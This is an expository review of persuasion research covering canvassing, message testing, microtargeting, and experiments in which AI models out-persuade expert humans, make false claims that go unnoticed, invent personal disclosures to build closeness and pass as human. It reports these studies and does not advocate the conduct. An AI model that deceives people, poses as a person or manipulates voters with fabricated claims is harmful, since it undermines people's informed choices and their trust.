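In 2015 *Science* retracted the first prominent study of the method after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in the data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial in Miami, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Canvassers talked to 501 voters for about ten minutes each, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice for at least three months. They also increased support for a law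 against discrimination, even after the researchers showed voters opposing arguments.

Kalla and Broockman tested which part of the method mattered in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which covers three experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations that included a non-judgemental exchange of stories changed attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. This effect is small, equivalent to 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, but it lasted unusually long, for at least four months. The other experiments found similar effects on attitudes to transgender people, including when the conversations were by phone.

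Deep canvassing may have worked where so much campaign contact failed because the canvassers listened. A voter who expects an argument may prepare to resist it, and listening gives them less to resist. The subject probably mattered too. Many people have thought less about transgender rights or immigration policy than about which party they support, and in a general election a canvasser has to overcome a party loyalty that may be decades old. Deep canvassing is therefore better evidence that people can change their views on issues than that they can change their vote for president.

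The method is expensive when people carry it out, because campaigns must recruit canvassers, train them to listen to views they may find offensive, and send them to houses where nobody is home. A chatbot could listen patiently at any hour, but it has no personal experiences to recount. It could invent a story, which would be manipulation, or pass on a real person's story with permission. The experiments don't establish whether voters would share a painful memory with a machine as readily as with a volunteer at the door.

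### Messages between friends

People already trust their friends, whereas a canvasser has to earn their trust. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) used data from Outvote, an app that helped people text their friends about voting. They estimated that in the 2018 midterms a message raised turnout by about 8 percentage points among friends who received one. That is similar to the effect of the letter about neighbours, but without the threat of exposure. However, users chose whom to text, so the result may not hold for acquaintances they didn't choose.

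Friends may have an advantage because people are more likely to read a text from someone they know, may care what that person thinks, and may expect to be asked later whether they voted. The first reason would also apply to a companion chatbot whose messages a user already reads every day, but the other two require the user to care about the chatbot's opinion of them. A campaign could avoid this problem by having AI draft messages for real friends to send, though the messages might lose some force if the recipients found out that AI had written them.

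This evidence concerns turnout, and a friend who can get someone to vote may have much less influence over whom they vote for. Friends also tend to share political views, so an app that asks supporters to text their friends will reach many people who need a reminder to vote but relatively few who need persuading.

### Can professionals tell what will work?

Campaigns pay consultants for advice on which messages will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how good such advice is likely to be. They measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

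Practitioners and members of the public both predicted the messages' effects barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better than the rest. Experts' forecasts about nudges had the same weakness.

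The result leaves little reason to pay an expert to choose between several messages when a survey could test them. Practitioners may still be useful in other ways. The study did not test how well they choose issues, recruit volunteers or decide where to spend money. They may also write better messages than an amateur would, even if they can't rank messages that are all competently written.

More and more campaigns test their messages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses every relevant experiment that American campaigns ran on a platform called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 respondents. All the advertisements supported Democrats or opposed Republicans. Because the researchers had the complete archive, campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

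The table shows the advertisements' effects on how likely people said they were to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The third column shows how much these effects varied between advertisements, excluding variation due to chance. The last column shows the estimated effect of the best of ten advertisements, assuming a campaign could identify it with certainty and the effects followed a bell curve.

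| Election | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 |

The differences between advertisements' persuasive effects are tiny, but large relative to the average effect. A presidential campaign that found its best advertisement would persuade viewers over 60% more effectively for the same airtime, though the effect would still be under 1.5 points when measured right after they watched it.

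Hewitt and colleagues examined whether campaigns could identify the best advertisements without testing them. Assistants recorded features that academics and consultants consider important, such as whether an advertisement was negative, gave new facts, aroused anger or used ordinary people as speakers. The researchers then compared these features with the advertisements' effects in all three sets of elections. Only one of the 39 comparisons gave a consistent and statistically significant result: in 2020, pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate, though they did not reliably do more to win votes. Other features that had predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

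One likely reason is that voters interpret an advertisement in light of what else they have heard. Advertising a candidate's record on health care may be worth the money only after an opponent has attacked it. If so, a machine that had memorised every past campaign would still have to run new tests.

Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate the value of those tests. They assumed that television advertising normally costs $200 per vote gained, that each advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that each survey respondent costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 5,000 votes without testing and 6,600 with it. One with $5 million would gain 25,000 without testing and about 40,200 with it. The simulations also suggest spending 10% to 13% of the media budget on tests.

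These figures depend on the assumption that advertisements that do better in surveys do better by the same proportion in real campaigns, which nobody has properly checked. The effect of an advertisement that works well at first might fade faster than the effects of its rivals. However, advertisements on policy issues that did better in one test also tended to do better in a second test six months later, which is somewhat reassuring.

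### Microtargeting

Microtargeting means choosing the message for each person or small group from data about them. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested its potential in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), which MIT News' *Study* summarises. They worked in two stages:

1. They showed various video advertisements to more than 23,000 people and measured the effects. Some supported an immigration bill and others concerned universal basic income.
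2. They randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group, a randomly chosen advertisement, the best advertisement overall, or the one that a statistical model predicted would work best for someone like them.

Matching advertisements to people by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding further characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not increase the benefit. The advantage of targeting differed a good deal between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

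Extra characteristics may not have helped because they left less data on each group. If a campaign divides people by party alone, each of the two groups provides thousands of responses. If it divides them by four characteristics with two values each, there are 16 groups, each with a sixteenth of the responses on average. These groups may differ more, but the campaign knows less about what works in each.

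A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 received up to nine facts about a participant, such as age and party, and wrote a message for that person. Other participants received a message written for someone with different characteristics, or a general message that used no personal information. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a control group.

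| Issue | Matched to the person | Matched to the wrong person | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the matched messages did no better than the general ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Using more facts about the person made no clear difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, as the digital twins did. Some people might dislike a crude appeal to "people like you" and prefer a good argument meant for anyone.

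The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they matched messages to people in different ways. Tappin and colleagues succeeded by using measured responses to choose advertisements, whereas the unsuccessful matching relied on GPT-4 to guess what would suit each person. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with two critics that their own result does not rule out effective AI personalisation. GPT-4 is also old by current standards, and the levers study later found a small benefit with newer models.

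Some researchers report better results from matching messages to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that a better match would lead about 2.5 more people in every 100 to rate an advertisement as persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit. But people who rate an advertisement as persuasive may not have changed their minds or their votes.

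Targeting may work better for turning people against a policy than for winning their support. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) assembled individual messages about climate policy for people in the UK from parts that a model predicted they would like or dislike. A single message made from the most popular parts raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52% and did better overall than the individual messages. However, messages that people were predicted to dislike reduced support by more than messages they were predicted to like increased it. A campaign against a policy could therefore show each person the part of it they would dislike most.

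### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made the most famous claims for microtargeting. It advertised that it held 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it could use such data to predict people's personalities and choose advertisements to suit them. In 2018 newspapers reported that the firm had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users, which Facebook later raised to as many as 87 million. Most of these users had never taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but had friends who had.

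The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users about what data it was collecting. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the firm's equipment and records. It reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the figure of 5,000 pieces of information was probably an exaggeration, that much of the data came from commercial suppliers, and that the firm's methods were mostly standard. It also found signs that staff had doubted the firm's public claims.

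The investigators did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes, and no published randomised trial has done so. *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* notes that outsiders lack the campaign and platform data needed to be sure, but that decades of research show how hard it is for campaigns to change people's minds. Trump's narrow victory in 2016 is weak evidence that the firm's methods worked, because almost anything could have decided a race that close. A firm that sells persuasion also has good reason to exaggerate its influence, and alarmed critics sometimes repeated its claims as fact.

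### Prospects for a machine persuader

Because expert intuition fails, human professionals have less of a head start over a machine. A machine can also make testing much cheaper. At the prices Hewitt and colleagues used, making 20 video advertisements costs $300,000, and testing each on 1,000 people costs another $50,000 in total. A language model could write 20 text messages for almost nothing, leaving only the $50,000 for testing. Small campaigns could then afford tests that now mainly benefit rich ones, although rich campaigns would still gain more because they can send the best message to more people.

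It is less clear whether conversation persuades people better than broadcasting does. Deep canvassing worked, and in the levers study a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people more than a written message did. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI conversations and customised messages did not clearly beat a single generic message. The approaches that worked had effects of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Ordinary canvassers also talk to voters face to face, and their average effect on general election votes was zero. The content of a conversation seems to matter more than having one. AI has since proved more persuasive than professional canvassers in text, but that means little if the canvassers were persuading hardly anyone.

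Results on how AI changes people's views about policies may not apply to elections, because voters can have firm party loyalties. Most experiments on AI persuasion use issues on which many people have weak views. Someone who has voted for the same party for 30 years may accept a chatbot's argument about sanctions on China and still vote as before.

Opposing campaigns can also cancel out each other's influence. Suppose one campaign's chatbot would move the average voter 5 points towards its candidate, and the other's would move them 5 points back. A voter who talks to both may end up where they started, even though each chatbot would show a sizeable effect if tested alone. A campaign gains from AI mainly when it reaches voters its rival does not, or uses the technology better. Local contests and obscure ballot measures may offer more such opportunities than a presidential race, because voters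 hear less from either side.

A machine can partly make up for fading effects by contacting voters again. If effects faded as fast as they did in the levers study, a campaign that persuaded people in September would lose more than half of its gain by November unless it followed up. A chatbot could do so every week at little cost, but voters can ignore each new message, and the rival campaign can send reminders too.

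## Does AI persuade better than skilled people?

Until 2025, experiments that compared AI with human persuaders mostly found them about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the results varied more than chance would explain. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message, so the average partly reflects models and formats that a persuader would no longer choose.

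Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received personal details such as the participant's age and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the details, its advantage was small enough to be chance. After finding a calculation error, the researchers reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that GPT-4 with personal details was not significantly better than GPT-4 without them, which weakens the evidence that tailoring helped. They had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did.

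Human persuaders in such experiments may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid them for succeeding. Quiz takers answered ten questions and earned money for correct answers. On each question, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the one a human argued for 59.9% of the time.

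People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones, while human persuaders moved it to 78% and 62% respectively. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall. So by mid-2025, at least one model could persuade better than motivated amateurs.

### The expert comparison

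Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much more skilled people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

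| Human persuaders | Experience | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None required | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Won through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 5.9 |

The experts were well placed to show their skill. They could prepare their issues in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters also held about five practice conversations each. The 19 canvassers earned £140 an hour and received their issues a week beforehand.

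AI did much better than these canvassers, even though they raised agreement by 6.9 points compared with the control group. Beating ordinary canvassing might be easier, because it has so little effect in general elections.

The table also shows that expertise made little difference. Subtracting AI's lead over debaters from its lead over random laypeople suggests that debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than the laypeople, which is less than AI's lead over the debaters. Individuals within the same group differed even less, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points after the researchers allowed for chance. No individual in the first two experiments was more persuasive than AI.

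AI was also better at persuading people who initially opposed the position. Of those who talked to AI, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

The humans' choice of approach does not seem to explain why they lost. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts. Deep canvassers have used similar techniques successfully in person, so the techniques may work less well in a typed chat, or may depend on training that these persuaders lacked.

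### Coached debaters and a slower AI

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what AI would have written at important moments in their conversations. The researchers also tested a slowed-down AI, whose messages had to match the debaters' in length and timing.

Controlling the length was harder than it sounds, because models told to write a certain number of words often write more or fewer. The researchers therefore adjusted the instruction every day, so that the overall average would end up in the right place:

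new target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words per message. If the AI had averaged 63 words over the first quarter of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.25 × 63) ÷ 0.75 = 47 words.

The table gives the results, comparing each group with full-speed AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind full-speed AI |
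|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(The lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters in the earlier table is smaller than 6.0 because it compares them with AI from all three experiments.)

Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and AI. It may have narrowed it, although AI's own performance could also have differed between the two experiments. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's writing, it only tied with the coached debaters, so its lead over them seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. Because the researchers applied both limits together, we can't tell which mattered more.

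The interface probably added to the humans' disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A professional who works by text message could do both, and might write considerably more than 54 words in 95 seconds.

### Claims, true and false

Writing more allows a persuader to make more claims. Full-speed AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number, which Hackenburg and colleagues call claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining difference between humans and AI was less than one point and could easily be due to chance.

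Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the slowed AI seemed more human.

The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade people better. Each claim may add a little to the case. People may also treat a long list of claims as a sign that the case is strong, even if they don't examine each one. Or a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to hit on one that matters to the listener. To illustrate this last possibility, suppose each claim has a 3% chance of being the one that changes a particular person's mind:

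12 claims: 1 − 0.97¹² = 31% chance of at least one success
37 claims: 1 − 0.97³⁷ = 68% chance of at least one success

On these numbers, a persuader who made three times as many claims would succeed only about twice as often. A persuader who knew the listener well might pick the right claim first and not need the other 36.

Accurate claims did not persuade people more than inaccurate ones, probably because people usually couldn't tell which was which. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

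In the levers study, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But if a persuader runs out of true claims and continues with false ones, the listener is unlikely to notice. In the expert comparison, some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

The researchers randomly assigned speed and length but did not vary the number of claims separately, so something other than claim density may make long messages persuasive. AI does not need a confident style to win. In the expert comparison, it used fewer words such as "completely" and "totally" than the humans did and still won. Liu and colleagues had suggested that AI wins by sounding certain, because Claude used more of these words than humans did in their study, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful.

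### Differences between models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found less support for the idea that facts are what persuade people. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two survey experiments. Participants discussed either raising the US minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents.

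In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Chatbots also moved opinion against the minimum wage increase by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated from an earlier study that a campaign advertisement would have moved it by 5.9. The advertisements lasted about a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so AI was not necessarily more persuasive per minute of attention.

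In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Some chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade, and others received the instruction that had worked best in the levers study, which was to use information. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Told to use information |
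|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last overall, as they had in the first experiment with some earlier models, but the exact order is uncertain. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points and GPT-5 by 2.2. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 points, so only Claude's lead over Grok is clear. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most consistently persuasive model in the expert comparison. The companies behind these models have all since released newer ones, so anyone choosing a model for persuasion today would need new tests.

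The instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT-5 much less so. To investigate, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Naming sources and giving numbers were not associated with how far people changed their views. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, was the strategy most strongly associated with larger changes, and GPT-5 did this most when it had only the plain instruction. Directly rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes.

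These associations don't show causation. A chatbot may suggest an action because the person already seems persuaded, or argue harder because the person is resisting. The ratings also measured something different from claim density, since a chatbot can make many claims without naming sources. Still, the number of claims explains AI's lead over humans better than it explains why different instructions work best for Claude and GPT-5.

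### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether AI can also change people's preferences between candidates. In the American part of the study, a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

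According to Scientific American, the conversations moved Americans by a couple of points, and some of the effect remained a month later. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less.

A shift of a couple of points is small compared with the effects on policy views, but it is larger than the 0.85 points by which the average presidential advertisement moved voting intentions in the Swayable tests of 2020. But the two figures come from different people, questions and elections, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons. Lin and colleagues' results show that AI can change voters' preferences, although a skilled human might have done the same in an equally long conversation.

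The difference between countries may reflect how much voters had already heard. If they know the main arguments, a chatbot that persuades by supplying information can tell them less that is new.

### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 UK adults talked to AI about causes such as preventing nuclear war and improving the welfare of pigs. AI increased the signing of real petitions, which required a name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Giving people facts about the issue won many signatures, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies tested. If AI persuades by supplying information, it might therefore be worse at getting people to act.

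The attitude changes came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Letting the model choose among all the strategies produced the most signatures, but only slightly more than helping people plan when and how to sign or leading them through a series of small commitments (one of Cialdini's rules).

The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran a donation experiment to compare AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, an approach the earlier experiments had tested.

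AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6p increase from canvassers. Compared with canvassers, AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something, and those who gave donated about 13p more on average.

People gave up real money, which is strong evidence that AI can do more than change ratings on a scale. But the most anyone could lose was £1, which they had only just received. Appco UK's campaign for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Asking people for that much of their own money would be a harder test, and the canvassers' experience might make more of a difference.

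The result also complicates the explanation based on claim density. The slowed-down AI argued only about policy, so nobody knows whether it would also have lost its lead in fundraising. Afterwards, people rated AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, with the largest difference in helping them plan to give. However, people who feel convinced may rate everything about their conversation partner more highly.

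### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same issues a second time, after a median of ten months. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead (plausible range 0.5 to 2.4).

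Most, but not all, of AI's effect therefore disappeared. If it had shrunk by 60% every month, roughly the loss over the first month in the levers study, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. A small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest. That lasting change also makes it less likely that people had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because they would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

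The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Charities depend heavily on repeat donors, and one conversation with AI was apparently not enough to create them.

### Skills the experiments did not test

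All of these conversations were in writing, which favours an AI that can produce 294 words in under a second. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People commonly speak at around 150 words a minute, and listeners would struggle to follow an AI that spoke much faster. If AI's lead comes from producing more words in the same time, that lead should shrink in spoken conversation.

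Human persuaders may also gain from being seen and heard, especially where rapport or personal standing matters, but showing their face and being sympathetic may help them less than they expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening over video did not increase persuasion.

The persuaders and participants were strangers to each other. A doctor who writes to a patient, or a friend who sends a reminder to vote, already has trust that a stranger lacks, which may be why texts from friends raised turnout so much. AI's lead over expert strangers doesn't show that it would persuade better than an amateur whom the listener already trusts.

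The study also didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Salespeople decide which customers deserve more time and find out what they can afford. Negotiators can offer something in return rather than only argue for a fixed position. AI may be good at these tasks too, but a policy debate doesn't test them well.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and many took part several times. AI also had an advantage in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so its lead is unlikely to depend on one unusual kind of volunteer. People who would never join such a study might still respond differently.

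### Does winning by volume show social understanding?

If AI beat the experts only by writing more, that might be weak evidence that it had learned how people behave. Someone can write a leaflet with 37 claims without understanding the people who read it.

The slowed-down AI is the best evidence against dismissing the result this way. With messages of about the same length and the same delays, it was as persuasive as coached elite debaters, so it must have chosen its words about as well as they did. The full-speed AI had this skill and also wrote faster than any human could.

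However, AI may persuade well mostly because it knows the subject. A persuader who knows hundreds of facts about housing can make a good case to almost anyone. In the levers study, a written message from GPT-4o had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with it, and information about the participant added little. This suggests that much of AI's persuasive power doesn't depend on understanding the individual. The rest may come from answering people's objections, which requires at least some understanding of what they mean.

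Researchers could test this more directly by taking the replies AI wrote to one resident who worries about the cost of the town's swimming pool and showing them to another resident with the same worry. If these worked as well as replies written for the second resident, AI would need to understand common objections but not the person raising them. If they worked much less well, AI's ability to adapt to the individual would explain more of its success.

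Social understanding also includes knowing how to stay believable, which Claude did less well than people in Liu and colleagues' quiz. Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and the rate at which they followed its advice then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference to how often they followed that person's advice.

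This may be because people forgave a human for what looked like a mistake but distrusted a fluent, confident partner that had misled them. The result suggests that a dishonest chatbot would have more trouble persuading someone over many conversations than winning a single argument. It doesn't show that an honest chatbot would lose trust, because Claude was following instructions to argue for wrong answers.

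## Can a machine build a relationship with a person?

AI outperformed expert persuaders in conversations between strangers. A machine that became someone's friend might also gain some of the trust that people place in their friends.

### What closeness consists of

Psychologists have long held that people become close by telling each other about themselves. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known version of this theory, which Altman and Taylor published in 1973. Disclosure has breadth (the range of subjects and the time spent on them) and depth (how personal they are). As two people's disclosures grow in breadth and depth, a bond forms. It helps if each responds with understanding, approval and care. Over time they also build a shared history and invest in each other.

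Suppose Nadia, the swimmer, tells a friend that she is afraid of losing her job. The friend says the waiting must be awful, admits to having been sacked once, and asks a week later how things are going. When Nadia loses the job, the friend lends her money and gives up a weekend to help her apply for others.

A chatbot can reply sympathetically and, if it has a memory, ask a follow-up question a week later. It can only imitate the friend's confession, because it has never been sacked. It can't sacrifice a weekend as the friend did, because there is nothing else it would rather do with the time. The friend also took a risk by confessing, since Nadia might have repeated the story to someone else. People judge whether a friend cares about them partly by such sacrifices and risks, and a chatbot makes no sacrifices and takes no risks.

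### Closeness in fifteen minutes

Imitation may still be enough to make someone feel close. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 492 students in Germany. The study used an exercise that makes strangers feel close quickly, in which two people take turns answering the same questions. Some participants got small talk, while others got "deep talk", which included questions about things like their most treasured memory.

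Participants thought they were exchanging answers with someone online. Their partner's answers actually came either from students who had written them earlier in a laboratory or from PaLM 2, an old Google model that had made up six students and answered as each of them. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely to almost completely overlapping. The table gives the average ratings of participants who believed their partner was human.

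| Conversation | Answers written by people | Answers written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |

The difference in deep talk is about 0.36 standard deviations, while the difference in small talk could be due to chance. AI's answers to the deep questions used more words about the self, emotions and other people, which the researchers counted as disclosure, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. A student may hesitate to share a painful memory with a stranger, but a model has no reason to hesitate because it is making the memory up.

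The result is narrower than it sounds. The human answers came from only six people, who were not trying to make friends. All the answers were also written in advance, so no partner reacted to anything a participant said. The experiment tested disclosure but not responsiveness, which is probably what today's chatbots do best.

### What the label changes

Kleinert and colleagues also told some participants that their partner was an AI. These participants felt less close to their partner afterwards, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who thought they were talking to a person. They also wrote less, 182 words compared with 198.

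People expected to feel less close to an AI, but they warmed to it almost as fast as to a human. During the exercise, closeness ratings rose by 1.03 points among people who thought their partner was an AI and by 1.21 among those who thought it was human. This difference of 0.18 points is less than half of the final gap of 0.45, so most of the gap must have existed before the main questions began. Kleinert and colleagues conclude that AI did better than people only when participants thought it was human, though their test of whether the AI or human label changed AI's lead was inconclusive.

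Studies of empathy support the same conclusion. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarises nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. People rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had sent them.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants compared replies to people who had described a personal experience. They rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. This is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' result, because Rubin and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the label, while this study compared different words.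 A label can make readers value a message less, but AI's wording can still be good enough to make up for it. The participants were also judging replies to somebody else, and might have felt differently about replies to their own troubles.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that many people prefer a response from a person when they can choose. They may value the time someone spent on them, which an AI can't provide by wording its response better.

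### Passing as human

A machine can avoid the label by pretending to be a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play a game based on one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator messaged a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

Interrogators choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang. They picked it only 36% of the time when it did not play that character. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could recognise a poor imitation.

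The interrogators relied mostly on small talk and questions about opinions and feelings, and often judged their partners by style. Saying something bizarre to see how the partner reacted worked better, but few tried it. The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was an AI, so people with no reason to suspect a machine would presumably do worse. But a typical game had only eight messages, and a machine that poses as a friend has to keep its story consistent for much longer.

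### A month with a chatbot

A chatbot can affect a person in several ways that look alike in a single conversation but can become distinct over weeks. Someone may enjoy talking to the chatbot (liking), feel sad when it is gone (attachment), find it hard to manage without it (dependence), and be better or worse off for using it (wellbeing).

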